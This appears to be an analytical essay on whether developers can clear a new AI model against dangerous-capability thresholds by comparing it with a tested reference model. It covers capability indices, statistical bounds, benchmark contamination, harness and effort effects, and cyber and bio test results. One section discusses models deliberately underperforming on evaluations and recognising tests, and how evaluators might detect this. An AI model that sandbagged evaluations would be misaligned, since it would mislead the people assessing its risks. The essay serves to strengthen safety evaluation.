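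Anthropic has limited this kind of drift by going back to expert testing every two or three months, with Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The chains of comparisons in between have been short, but capability can still rise a lot within them. On its general capability index, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Opus 5.5 a score of 169.12. An index like this can shift when a developer adds benchmarks or models, so the two scores may not be on quite the same scale, but the seven-point difference is more than twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

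The reasons for a verdict can also change. In June, Anthropic's testers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations. By September, Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but it occasionally misrepresented what real papers had found, and Anthropic added this to its list of disqualifying weaknesses, along with poor technical calibration. Testers who look hard enough will find some weakness in any model, so if developers decide what disqualifies a model only after testing it, they can keep changing the list while the verdict stays the same. In Anthropic's favour, its assessments of all three Mythos models include the same two main weaknesses, poor judgement and a lack of new ideas.

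### When the threshold changes

Anthropic also changed the CB-2 threshold. Under the wording it applied to Mythos Preview, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" the attackers. Version 3.3 of the policy, which Anthropic applied from Opus 4.8 onwards, requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, all the way from designing a weapon to deploying it.

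ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. The Mythos Preview system card supports this description well. In it, Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, simply by making people more productive. Anthropic said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. It had already judged Mythos Preview by whether the model was like having a world-leading expert constantly available.

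The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 argues that the threshold's new wording makes it harder to meet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model that made an existing team of experts much faster, without replacing any of them, might not meet the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic took a similar position in August, saying its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers and still not meet the new threshold.

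Both sides have a point. The standard Anthropic applied in practice seems to have changed little, but the written standard requires much more help than before. The written standard is lower in one respect, though, because the weapon now needs only the potential for catastrophic harm, while the old wording required damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

The dispute limits what a comparison with Mythos Preview can show about Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was below the old threshold only as Anthropic interpreted it. Anthropic itself says Mythos Preview was over the threshold on a literal reading, so the comparison cannot show that Opus 4.8 was below it on that reading.

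Raising the threshold also widens the gap between it and every reference model. If R completes 11 stages of the attack on the power company and the threshold is 12, N could be dangerous even if it is only slightly better than R. If the developer raises the threshold to 15, it can accept an N that completes three more stages than R, although neither model has changed. A developer that rewords a threshold should therefore assess its reference models under both versions, at least until it has tested a new reference model.

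The wording mattered more for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, which is hard to distinguish from significant help. Read literally, the old wording would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold, so it could not have served as a reference for clearing Opus 5. Although Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it responded to the risk by restricting advanced biology research on Fable 5, the public version of the model.

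## Measuring that the new model is no more capable overall

A well-tested reference model helps only if the developer can show that the new model is no more capable overall. That takes a measure of general performance that works for both models, and some idea of how wrong the measure could be. On Anthropic's general capability index, Opus 4.8 scored 2.8 points below Mythos Preview. Whether that gap supports the second premise depends on how the index works and how large its errors are.

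### From many benchmarks to one number

Developers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models that took the easier ones. Epoch AI's index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

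score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is steep, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most tasks to passing most.

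Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch rescales the results for its published index.

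On the original scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an ability of 2.65. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or about 93%. OpenAI's earlier model o3, with an ability of 2.51, should score about 92%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 would score 65% and o3 would score 51%.

The 0.14 difference between them is larger than it looks. Ho and colleagues found that ability on this scale tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their fit, each unit of ability multiplies that length by about 40, so a difference of 0.14 corresponds to tasks about 1.7 times as long. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a factor of two in task length. A developer therefore can't treat two models as equally capable just because they are neighbours on the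 index.

To estimate uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved one model's estimated ability away from its best-fit value until the fit became 5% worse, and recorded the distance. The resulting range shows how precisely the available scores determine the ability. It is not a 95% confidence interval, and it doesn't show how much the ability would change if the index used other benchmarks.

That second kind of error can matter. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore raise Claude's position even if no Claude model changed. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, and chose to use one for simplicity.

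### Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced the AECI in its assessment of Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic combines public benchmarks with internal ones and can estimate a model's score from any subset of them. Internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. But outsiders cannot recalculate a score that depends on them, whereas Epoch publishes its code.

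Anthropic also uses the AECI to track whether AI progress is speeding up, which the Opus 4.8 system card discusses under automated AI research, in a section on the "capability trajectory". An index used this way can tolerate a fair amount of random error because errors partly cancel out over a long series of models, but they cancel very little when only two models are compared.

The number of benchmarks matters for the same reason. If the benchmarks' errors are independent and similar in size, the error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of benchmarks. A score from 11 benchmarks, the number used to calculate the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, is therefore about 1.5 times as uncertain as a score from 25.

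Suppose one benchmark estimates a model's position on the index with a standard error of 6 points. With 25 benchmarks for each model, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points. A 2.8-point lead for Mythos Preview would then be just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that Opus 4.8 was not the stronger model. With 11 benchmarks for Opus 4.8 and 25 for Mythos Preview, the standard error would rise to 2.2 points. At the same lead and confidence level, Opus 4.8 could then be up to 0.8 points ahead.

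The real error may be larger. Anthropic's published 95% interval for Mythos 5.1, from 158.20 to 169.00, implies a standard error of roughly 2.8 points, as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. If those two models' scores each had an independent error of that size, Opus 4.8 could be as much as 3.6 points stronger. This probably overstates the problem, because when two models are scored on the same tests, a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty shifts both scores in the same direction, and much of it cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

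The interval is also lopsided, extending 3.8 points below Mythos 5.1's score of 161.98 and 7.0 points above it. This is probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the limits of a very strong model. If R is stronger than its score suggests, the second premise is more likely to be true. But the new model's interval may also extend further above its score than below it, and that uncertainty weakens the developer's case.

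Anthropic could address most of this by publishing an interval for the difference between the two models on the index. It would score both models on the same benchmarks, then draw a random sample of those benchmarks with replacement, refit the index and record the difference, repeating the sampling and refitting a few thousand times. The spread of the differences would show how much the result depends on which benchmarks happened to be available, and with only 11 benchmarks it would depend on them a good deal.

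### OpenAI's index

OpenAI has a version too, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's November 2026 system card, discusses it directly after the tests of AI self-improvement. This suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses its index mainly to track its models' progress towards automated research. For self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to decide whether a model reaches the High threshold from "additional informational assessments". A general index would fit better in the second group, since good overall benchmark results don't show that a model can do a researcher's job.

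The two models in that card show how hard it can be to establish the second premise. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. A possible reference model for Sol is the older GPT-6 Astra, because the new Astra is over the threshold and no model OpenAI released before November had reached it.

Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 57 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI, puts Sol ahead on LifeVal, OpenAI's test of difficult everyday tasks. These results would be a weak basis for arguing that Sol is no more dangerous because it is no more capable overall. OpenAI had direct tests of self-improvement to rely on instead.

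Index scores also change when the company behind the index revises it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis gave it 61, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. By November, the same model scored about 57 on a new version of the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. Comparing September's 61 with November's 62 would show a one-point improvement, but on the new version the improvement was about five points. A developer should recalculate R's score every time rather than copy it from R's old system card.

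### Perplexity as an alternative

Late in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that does not need benchmarks. It reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In practice OpenAI tracks its logarithm, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower values are better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability only about 8% higher than GPT-3.5 did on a typical step, yet GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively and GPT-3.5 could not.

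Perplexity doesn't saturate as quiz scores do, and a developer with enough text can measure it very precisely. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later training. A developer who relied on perplexity alone could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was barely more capable than GPT-4.

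Perplexity scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between model families. Pachocki himself wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. In the comparison argument, perplexity is probably most useful as a warning. If N has a clearly lower perplexity than R, the developer should be suspicious of benchmark results that show no improvement, but similar perplexities should not reassure anyone.

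### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose R and N attempt the same 40 tasks. R solves 14 of them (35%) and N solves 12 (30%), and a standard statistical test finds no significant difference. A comparison this small would miss most real differences, so the result doesn't show that N is no more capable than R. If N's true success rate were 45% and R's 35%, the statistical test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time with 40 tasks per model.

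What the developer needs is an upper bound on N's advantage. Let *p*(N) and *p*(R) be the observed success rates and *n* the number of tasks per model. With 95% confidence, N's advantage is no larger than

*U* = *p*(N) − *p*(R) + 1.645 × √[*p*(N)(1 − *p*(N))/*n* + *p*(R)(1 − *p*(R))/*n*].

For 40 tasks, the square root is 0.105 and *U* is −0.05 + 0.172, or about 12 percentage points. N did worse in the test, but it could still be 12 points better. If the success rates stay at 30% and 35% while the number of tasks changes, the bound changes as follows:

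| Tasks per model | Upper bound on N's advantage |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12.2 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | −1.6 points |

A negative bound means N is worse by at least that much. The developer can support the second premise, with a margin *m*, if *U* is below *m*. Statisticians use the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, whereas the developer wants to show that the new model is not much better.

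The developer has to choose *m* before seeing the results, and should do the same with its reasons for excusing an exception. A sensible margin depends on how much general improvement it might take to use up R's headroom, and smaller margins require more tasks. If both models have a true success rate of 35%, the developer needs about 1,100 tasks per model for an 80% chance of showing that N's advantage is below 5 percentage points.

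The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks, such as ten bugs in one piece of software, and a model that understands the software may fix most of them. If 400 tasks come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 108 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from 0.4 points to about 5.5.

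Developers can get a tighter bound from a small test by comparing the models task by task. In the example with 40 tasks, suppose both models solved the same ten tasks, N alone solved two, and R alone solved four. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't show which model is better. Counting only the six on which they differed lowers the upper bound from 12 points to about 5. The approximation is rough with so few tasks, but the method needs no further testing if the developer kept the individual results. Publishing those results would let outsiders do the same calculation.

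More tasks reduce only random error. If something about the test favours R, a thousand tasks will give a very precise wrong answer.

### Leaked test questions

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose R has memorised a tenth of the tasks and would solve 35% of the rest, so it scores 41.5%. A new model that was trained on none of the tasks and solves 40% of them will look slightly weaker than R, although it is five points better on tasks that neither model has memorised.

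The newer model usually has the advantage, because its training data are more recent and so more likely to contain leaked questions. That would make N look too capable, which is a safe error here. But the comparison can understate N's capability relative to R's if the developer filters N's training data more strictly than it filtered R's, or replaces a leaked benchmark's questions after testing R.

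GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all of Astra's lead, but the new test doesn't show how much contamination had raised the original score.

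Fresh tasks are the right remedy, and both models should attempt them. But 20 tasks are very few. If each model solved ten of them, the upper bound on N's advantage would be 26 percentage points. A developer could instead use the small fresh set to check the large old one. If R does much worse on the fresh tasks than on old ones of similar difficulty, and N does not, the old set favours R and the developer should stop using it for comparisons.

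Models that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Anthropic blocked lists of websites when it tested Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. R and N need the same list, since a site that only one model could read would bias the comparison.

### A new model that performs below its ability

N's score can also be too low because testers have not yet learned to use it well. By the time R becomes a reference model, its developer may have spent months improving its prompts and tools. Testers may spend only a few days on N, using prompts written for R. In the kernel test of Opus 4.6, experimental software more than doubled the model's speedup. If R had that software and N had the standard version, N could look half as capable even if the two were equal.

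A model might also hold back deliberately, which collecting more tasks would not reveal. If N fails on purpose on one in ten of the tasks it could solve, its observed rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 33.3%, and the upper bound for 400 tasks rises from 0.4 points to about 4.

There is no clear measured case of a developer underestimating a model's general ability for this reason, but there are some warning signs. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The new model also scored slightly lower on the tests for the High level of biological capability, although its general score on Artificial Analysis's index rose by about five points. Mowshowitz wondered whether it had underperformed deliberately, but said his worry was mostly general and did not come from those scores. Chance, refusals or a change in training could equally explain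 a small drop. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic found hints of test awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, but the effects on behaviour appeared modest.

Developers can guard against weak elicitation by giving N at least as much effort as R received, including writing prompts for N and fine-tuning it on similar tasks. If a little fine-tuning raises N's score sharply and barely changes R's, the original comparison was unfair. Developers can also test a version of N without safeguards to see whether N fails a task because it can't do it or because it refuses.

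Detecting deliberate underperformance requires further checks. When assessing Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and observed how its behaviour changed. Evaluators could use the same technique on general benchmarks, with R as a control. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity may damage its performance, so an unchanged score would not rule out deliberate underperformance, but a higher score would be strong evidence that N had been underperforming deliberately.

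### Different software and different effort

A harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, passes back its answers and manages what the model remembers. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Willison explains that the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

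The 37-point gap comes from a single model. If testers had run R with the Provider Adapter and N with the standard harness, N could have been the same model as R and still passed the comparison easily. Epoch's data have a milder version of this problem, because Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same supporting software for every model.

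Using one harness for both models removes the most obvious unfairness, but that harness may suit R better. Running both models with each harness and comparing their best results is safer. If the developer can't run every combination, N should get the better conditions, because the error would then make N look too capable.

Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, causes a similar problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at a setting called "xhigh" on all 122 tasks, while Fable ran at its maximum effort on 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine tasks, on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

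If Fable averaged 50% on the other tasks, full marks on all nine missing tasks would raise its score by 3.7 points, which is not enough to close the gap. They would erase Astra's lead only if Fable's average was below about 25%. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore fairly safe on this point, and the lower effort setting, if anything, held Astra back. But OpenAI was trying to show that its model was better, while a developer making the comparison argument wants to show that its new model, N, is no better. Using a lower effort setting for N and different sets of tasks would therefore work in that developer's favour.

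Even at the same setting, models can do different amounts of work. Mynavi News reported that, at their highest settings on Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task, GPT-6.2 Astra $4.00 and GPT-6.2 Sol $1.01. Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about a sixth of the price, so someone with a fixed budget could run Sol six times for each attempt by the older model. If the attempts were independent and that person could recognise a correct answer, Sol would be more useful to them despite the tie, because a model with a 30% success rate on a single attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts 88% of the time.

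OpenAI tests capability at maximum effort to estimate an upper bound on what a model can do. Its GPT-5.6 card also plots performance against effort, which is more informative than one score because the curves for two models can cross. N might be weaker than R at low effort and stronger at high effort. The second premise would require N's curve to stay below R's, or exceed it by no more than the margin, at every effort level users can reach.

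OpenAI warns in the same GPT-5.6 card that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Using recent snapshots can undermine a comparison argument. If R has improved since experts tested it for dangerous capabilities, N may be no better than today's R but better than the R they tested. The developer should compare N with the tested snapshot, or show that R has not changed since it was tested.

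According to Aigazine, Epoch's index now uses each model's best result across all settings. This is reasonable for estimating peak ability, but it favours a model that had more attempts. Mythos Preview's scores, which take the best of several snapshots, have the same problem. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, a reference model tested at six equally good settings would gain about 1.4 points over a new model tested at two. Giving both models the same number of attempts and settings removes this advantage.

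Readers can check these things only if developers report the conditions accurately. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the token limit it had reported for one test from a million to unlimited. The scores stayed the same, but a fair comparison on that test would require running the other model without a token limit too.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When R has the maximum score on a benchmark, N cannot beat it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no future model can score higher there, however dangerous it is. Two models can also tie at the bottom. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their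 answer keys. Two models that score 94% may both have solved every question that can be solved.

A test measures ability less precisely as scores approach 100%. On the logistic curve, a small increase in ability raises a score *s* by α*s*(1 − *s*) times the increase. That multiplier is 0.25α at a score of 50% and less than 0.05α at 95%. Random error is also smaller near the top, but a developer still needs more than five times as many tasks at 95% as at 50% to measure ability equally well. On WinoGrande, an extreme case, the predicted scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 83% and 93%, although the two models came out more than two years apart.

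A benchmark that both models have nearly saturated does little harm in an index, because the fitting method draws most of its information from tests in the middle of the range. But it inflates the number of benchmarks. If four of 11 are nearly saturated, the index in effect has about seven. Such benchmarks do more harm in a simple tally of wins and losses, where a tie at 99% looks like evidence that N is no better.

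Before they see N's results, developers should therefore decide which range of scores counts, for instance 10% to 90% for R, and leave out benchmarks outside it. If they leave out a saturated test, they need a harder one to replace it, and for the strongest models there may be none. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. A developer can still run R and N on new, harder tasks and compare the results directly, without placing those tasks on any scale.

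## Whether general performance bounds a particular dangerous capability

Even a perfect index measures only general performance. The developer still needs a reason to believe the third premise, that a model no better than R in general is no better, or not much better, at the dangerous task. The comparison argument depends most on this premise.

### Why dangerous skills might follow general ability

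To break into a network, an attacker has to read code, plan many steps ahead and recover from mistakes. A model that improves at software engineering tends to improve at all of these. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, increasingly sees attack skills emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy, without training aimed at attacks. The institute also found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in its cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims had pointed to similar ties on a range of cyber benchmarks. If general ability drives these skills, rival companies should reach the same level at about the same time, though two models are a small sample.

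Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity and thinks its skill there probably comes from general improvement. Yet the model produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 had produced two. If Anthropic is right, dangerous skill can rise a long way with general ability alone. But the comparison argument needs the converse, that dangerous skill cannot rise much unless general ability rises too, and Opus 5's improvement is no evidence for that.

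The argument also has statistical support. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single ability score, and the resulting rankings broadly matched users' experience. If one score can summarise dozens of benchmarks, it may predict the result on another. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence that general capability and scale often explain high scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety, a problem known as "safetywashing". But a score that predicts most benchmarks well can still be wrong about the one for a dangerous capability, so the developer also needs to know how large the prediction errors usually are.

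### How far one number can be off

Suppose a model's dangerous capability D equals its general performance G plus a deviation. The deviation is positive for a model that is unusually good at the dangerous task and negative for one that is unusually bad at it. Across models, deviations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. R has a G of 100, and testers measured its D at 98, so its deviation is −2. The threshold T is 102. N has a G of 97.5, and nobody has tested its D. (All these numbers are invented.)

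If N's deviation is unrelated to R's, the best guess for N's D is 97.5. N has about a 7% chance of crossing the threshold, which requires a deviation above 4.5, or 1.5 standard deviations. It has about a 43% chance of exceeding R's D, which requires a deviation above 0.5. A developer that wrote "N is no better than R at the dangerous task" would therefore be wrong almost half the time, even though N would usually be below the threshold.

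R's own test result has no effect on that 7%. The chance would be the same if testers had measured R's D at 95 or at 101. The developer learns something about N from an expensive test of R only if the two models tend to deviate in the same direction, as they might if they share training data and methods. If the correlation between their deviations is ρ, N's expected deviation is −2ρ and its standard deviation shrinks to 3√(1 − ρ²):

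| Correlation between deviations | Chance that N exceeds T | Chance that N exceeds R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 12% |

The third premise allowed N to exceed R at the dangerous task by up to *e*. At 95% confidence, *e* is 4.4 in the top row, which is more than R's headroom of 4, so the argument fails. In the bottom row, *e* is 0.9, well below that headroom, so the argument succeeds.

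The chance of a dangerous N depends heavily on the correlation. If the developer believes the correlation is 0.8 and it is actually 0.5, that chance is about fifty times what the developer thinks. If the developer can leave the safeguards off only when the chance is below 0.1%, doing so would be reasonable at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0.5. A high correlation is plausible for a small update that reuses its predecessor's data and methods. There is much less reason to expect one between models from different companies, so a developer that uses a rival's model as its reference is probably closer to the top row.

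General ability can explain nearly all of the differences across a wide range of models, yet it may explain much less of the differences among the leading ones. If G has a standard deviation of 10 across all models, it accounts for 100/(100 + 9), or 92%, of the variance in D. Among a few leading models, where G might have a standard deviation of only 2, it accounts for 4/(4 + 9), or 31%. A sample that includes very old and very weak models therefore makes an index look more useful than it is for comparing two new ones.

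### Small differences on the index, large differences in hacking

Anthropic's system cards contain enough results for a rough check. The table gives the AECI and scores on some tests of dangerous skills for five Claude models from 2026. In the Firefox test, partial success means at least gaining control of a processor register, a step towards a full exploit. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points per attempt. In every column, a higher score means a more capable model.

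| Model | AECI | Firefox, at least partial success | Firefox, full exploit | ExploitBench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.66 | 0.50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.45 | 0.47 |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 9.90 | 0.574 |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.80 | 0.56 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.14 | 0.59 |

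The AECI scores for the first three models are from May, and those for the other two are from July. Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time, but it says the resulting shifts are well within the index's margins of error.

Mythos Preview was only 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index, yet it was eight times as likely to produce a full Firefox exploit. Most of that difference arose in the last step. Both models usually got partway, but from there Mythos Preview completed the exploit 82% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 13% of the time.

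Long tasks can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in results. If an attack has 20 independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 89% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 10% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it completes the attack 67% of the time. In a post on exploit benchmarks, Anthropic describes a similar pattern on ExploitBench. Every language model it discusses could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress in building attacks inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic calls escaping from the sandbox the next "capability cliff".

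The Firefox gap does not show that the index ranked the two models wrongly, because the index's formula allows for such a jump if the test has a steep slope. Fitting that formula to the Firefox results of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 alone predicts a score of about 86% for Mythos Preview, which actually scored 70.8%. The estimate is rough because Opus 4.7 succeeded in only three of 250 trials.

The steep slope leaves very little room for error in the second premise, because each extra point on the index in this range multiplies the odds of a full exploit by roughly three or four. If Opus 4.8 were the reference model and N scored one point higher, a developer could easily call the two models comparable, but N would probably produce a full exploit in 23% to 30% of trials instead of 8.8%.

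Opus 5 is harder to reconcile with a single general ability. It scored 0.8 points above Mythos 5 on the index, a difference Anthropic considers statistically meaningless, but produced far fewer full exploits in Firefox. Based on the slope between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, its rate of full exploits would have been above 99%. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model tries to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, gave a similar result. Opus 5 found at least a crash on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 took full control of the program on only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In multi-stage simulated attacks designed by the security company Irregular, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time and Mythos 5 47.0%.

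Opus 5 was the newer of the two models, so comparing them on the index would have led to a harmless mistake. Anthropic would have expected Opus 5 to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, when it was actually worse. The mistake would have been dangerous if the models had come in the opposite order. Mythos 5 would have passed a comparison with Opus 5 because its index score was slightly lower, even though it was much better at turning flaws into attacks.

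Something close to this happened two months later. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index, almost the same as Opus 5 had scored in July, though the scores come from different editions of the index. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.1 directly and did not need to compare index scores, but a developer with only those two scores would have had no warning of the difference in cyber capability.

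The AI Security Institute found much less difference between the models. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and the model completed the attack on one of them in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small companies with weak security once inside the network. These networks have weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need the difficult new exploits that the Firefox test requires. Mowshowitz understood how the institute reached its conclusion but did not think Opus 5 belonged in the same category as the Mythos models. Whether Opus 5 is an exception to the third premise depends on whether the danger is attacks on weakly secured networks or attacks that require new exploits.

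### Weaker models that do better

On several individual tests, a model with a lower general score has done better than one with a higher score. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, a model forecasts a time series, and Anthropic treats an error below 5.3 as equal to 40 hours of human work. Opus 5 missed that threshold with an error of 5.68, while Opus 4.7, which was eight points lower on the index, met it with an error of 4.78. With Opus 5 as the reference, this case meets every condition of the comparison argument, but the conclusion that the weaker model must also miss the threshold is false. The task covers only a small part of AI research, and Anthropic no longer bases its decisions on it.

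Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did worse than two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, at designing RNA sequences. But Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.8 on three cyber tests, including CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. No single ranking of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 fits both the biology and the cyber results.

Another reversal came from "Cooling Tower", the AI Security Institute's simulated industrial control system. By July 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed the attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 never completed it, though both scored higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index. This may be luck, since if Mythos 5 also had ten attempts and the two Mythos models were equally good, Mythos Preview would get all three successes about one time in ten. But Mythos Preview also completed more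 steps on average than either newer model. An attack on industrial equipment is also much closer to the danger in the power-company example than a general benchmark is.

How much a reversal matters depends on whether the danger requires one skill or many. For some cyberattacks, one working exploit is enough, so a model that can write one could be dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else. A new biological weapon requires design, testing, production and release. If N were better than R at ranking RNA sequences but worse at everything else the project needs, that one advantage would not make N dangerous. The third premise is therefore easier to defend for CB-2 than for exploits, provided the general tests cover at least some of the skills that limit a weapons project.

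### Choices made in training

In the invented example, the deviations were random, but developers cause some of them. Training N heavily on network security raises its deviation in that subject, and leaving the subject out lowers it. Before comparing the two models, a developer should check whether N had more training on the dangerous subject than R. It can find this in its own records without running any tests, but it would usually have to guess about a rival's model.

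Mowshowitz thinks the lack of cyber training partly explains why Opus 5 was weaker at exploits. He also suspects that size matters, because he thinks making a model larger helps more with the most complex and dangerous tasks than with everyday work. The results for Sonnet 5 fit this idea. Anthropic called it broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 when assessing it for CB-2, but found it less capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. It succeeded in 3.3% of Irregular's attack simulations, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic had not optimised Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks either, so these results cannot separate the effects of size and training.

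If Mowshowitz is right about size, then when a small model and a large one tie on general performance, the large one is probably better at the most dangerous tasks. The comparison is therefore safer when the new model is smaller than the reference model. Anthropic has mostly made this safer comparison, judging Opus and Sonnet models against Mythos models. But Mowshowitz expects the protection to be temporary, because even a small model without cyber training will eventually become dangerous if it keeps improving.

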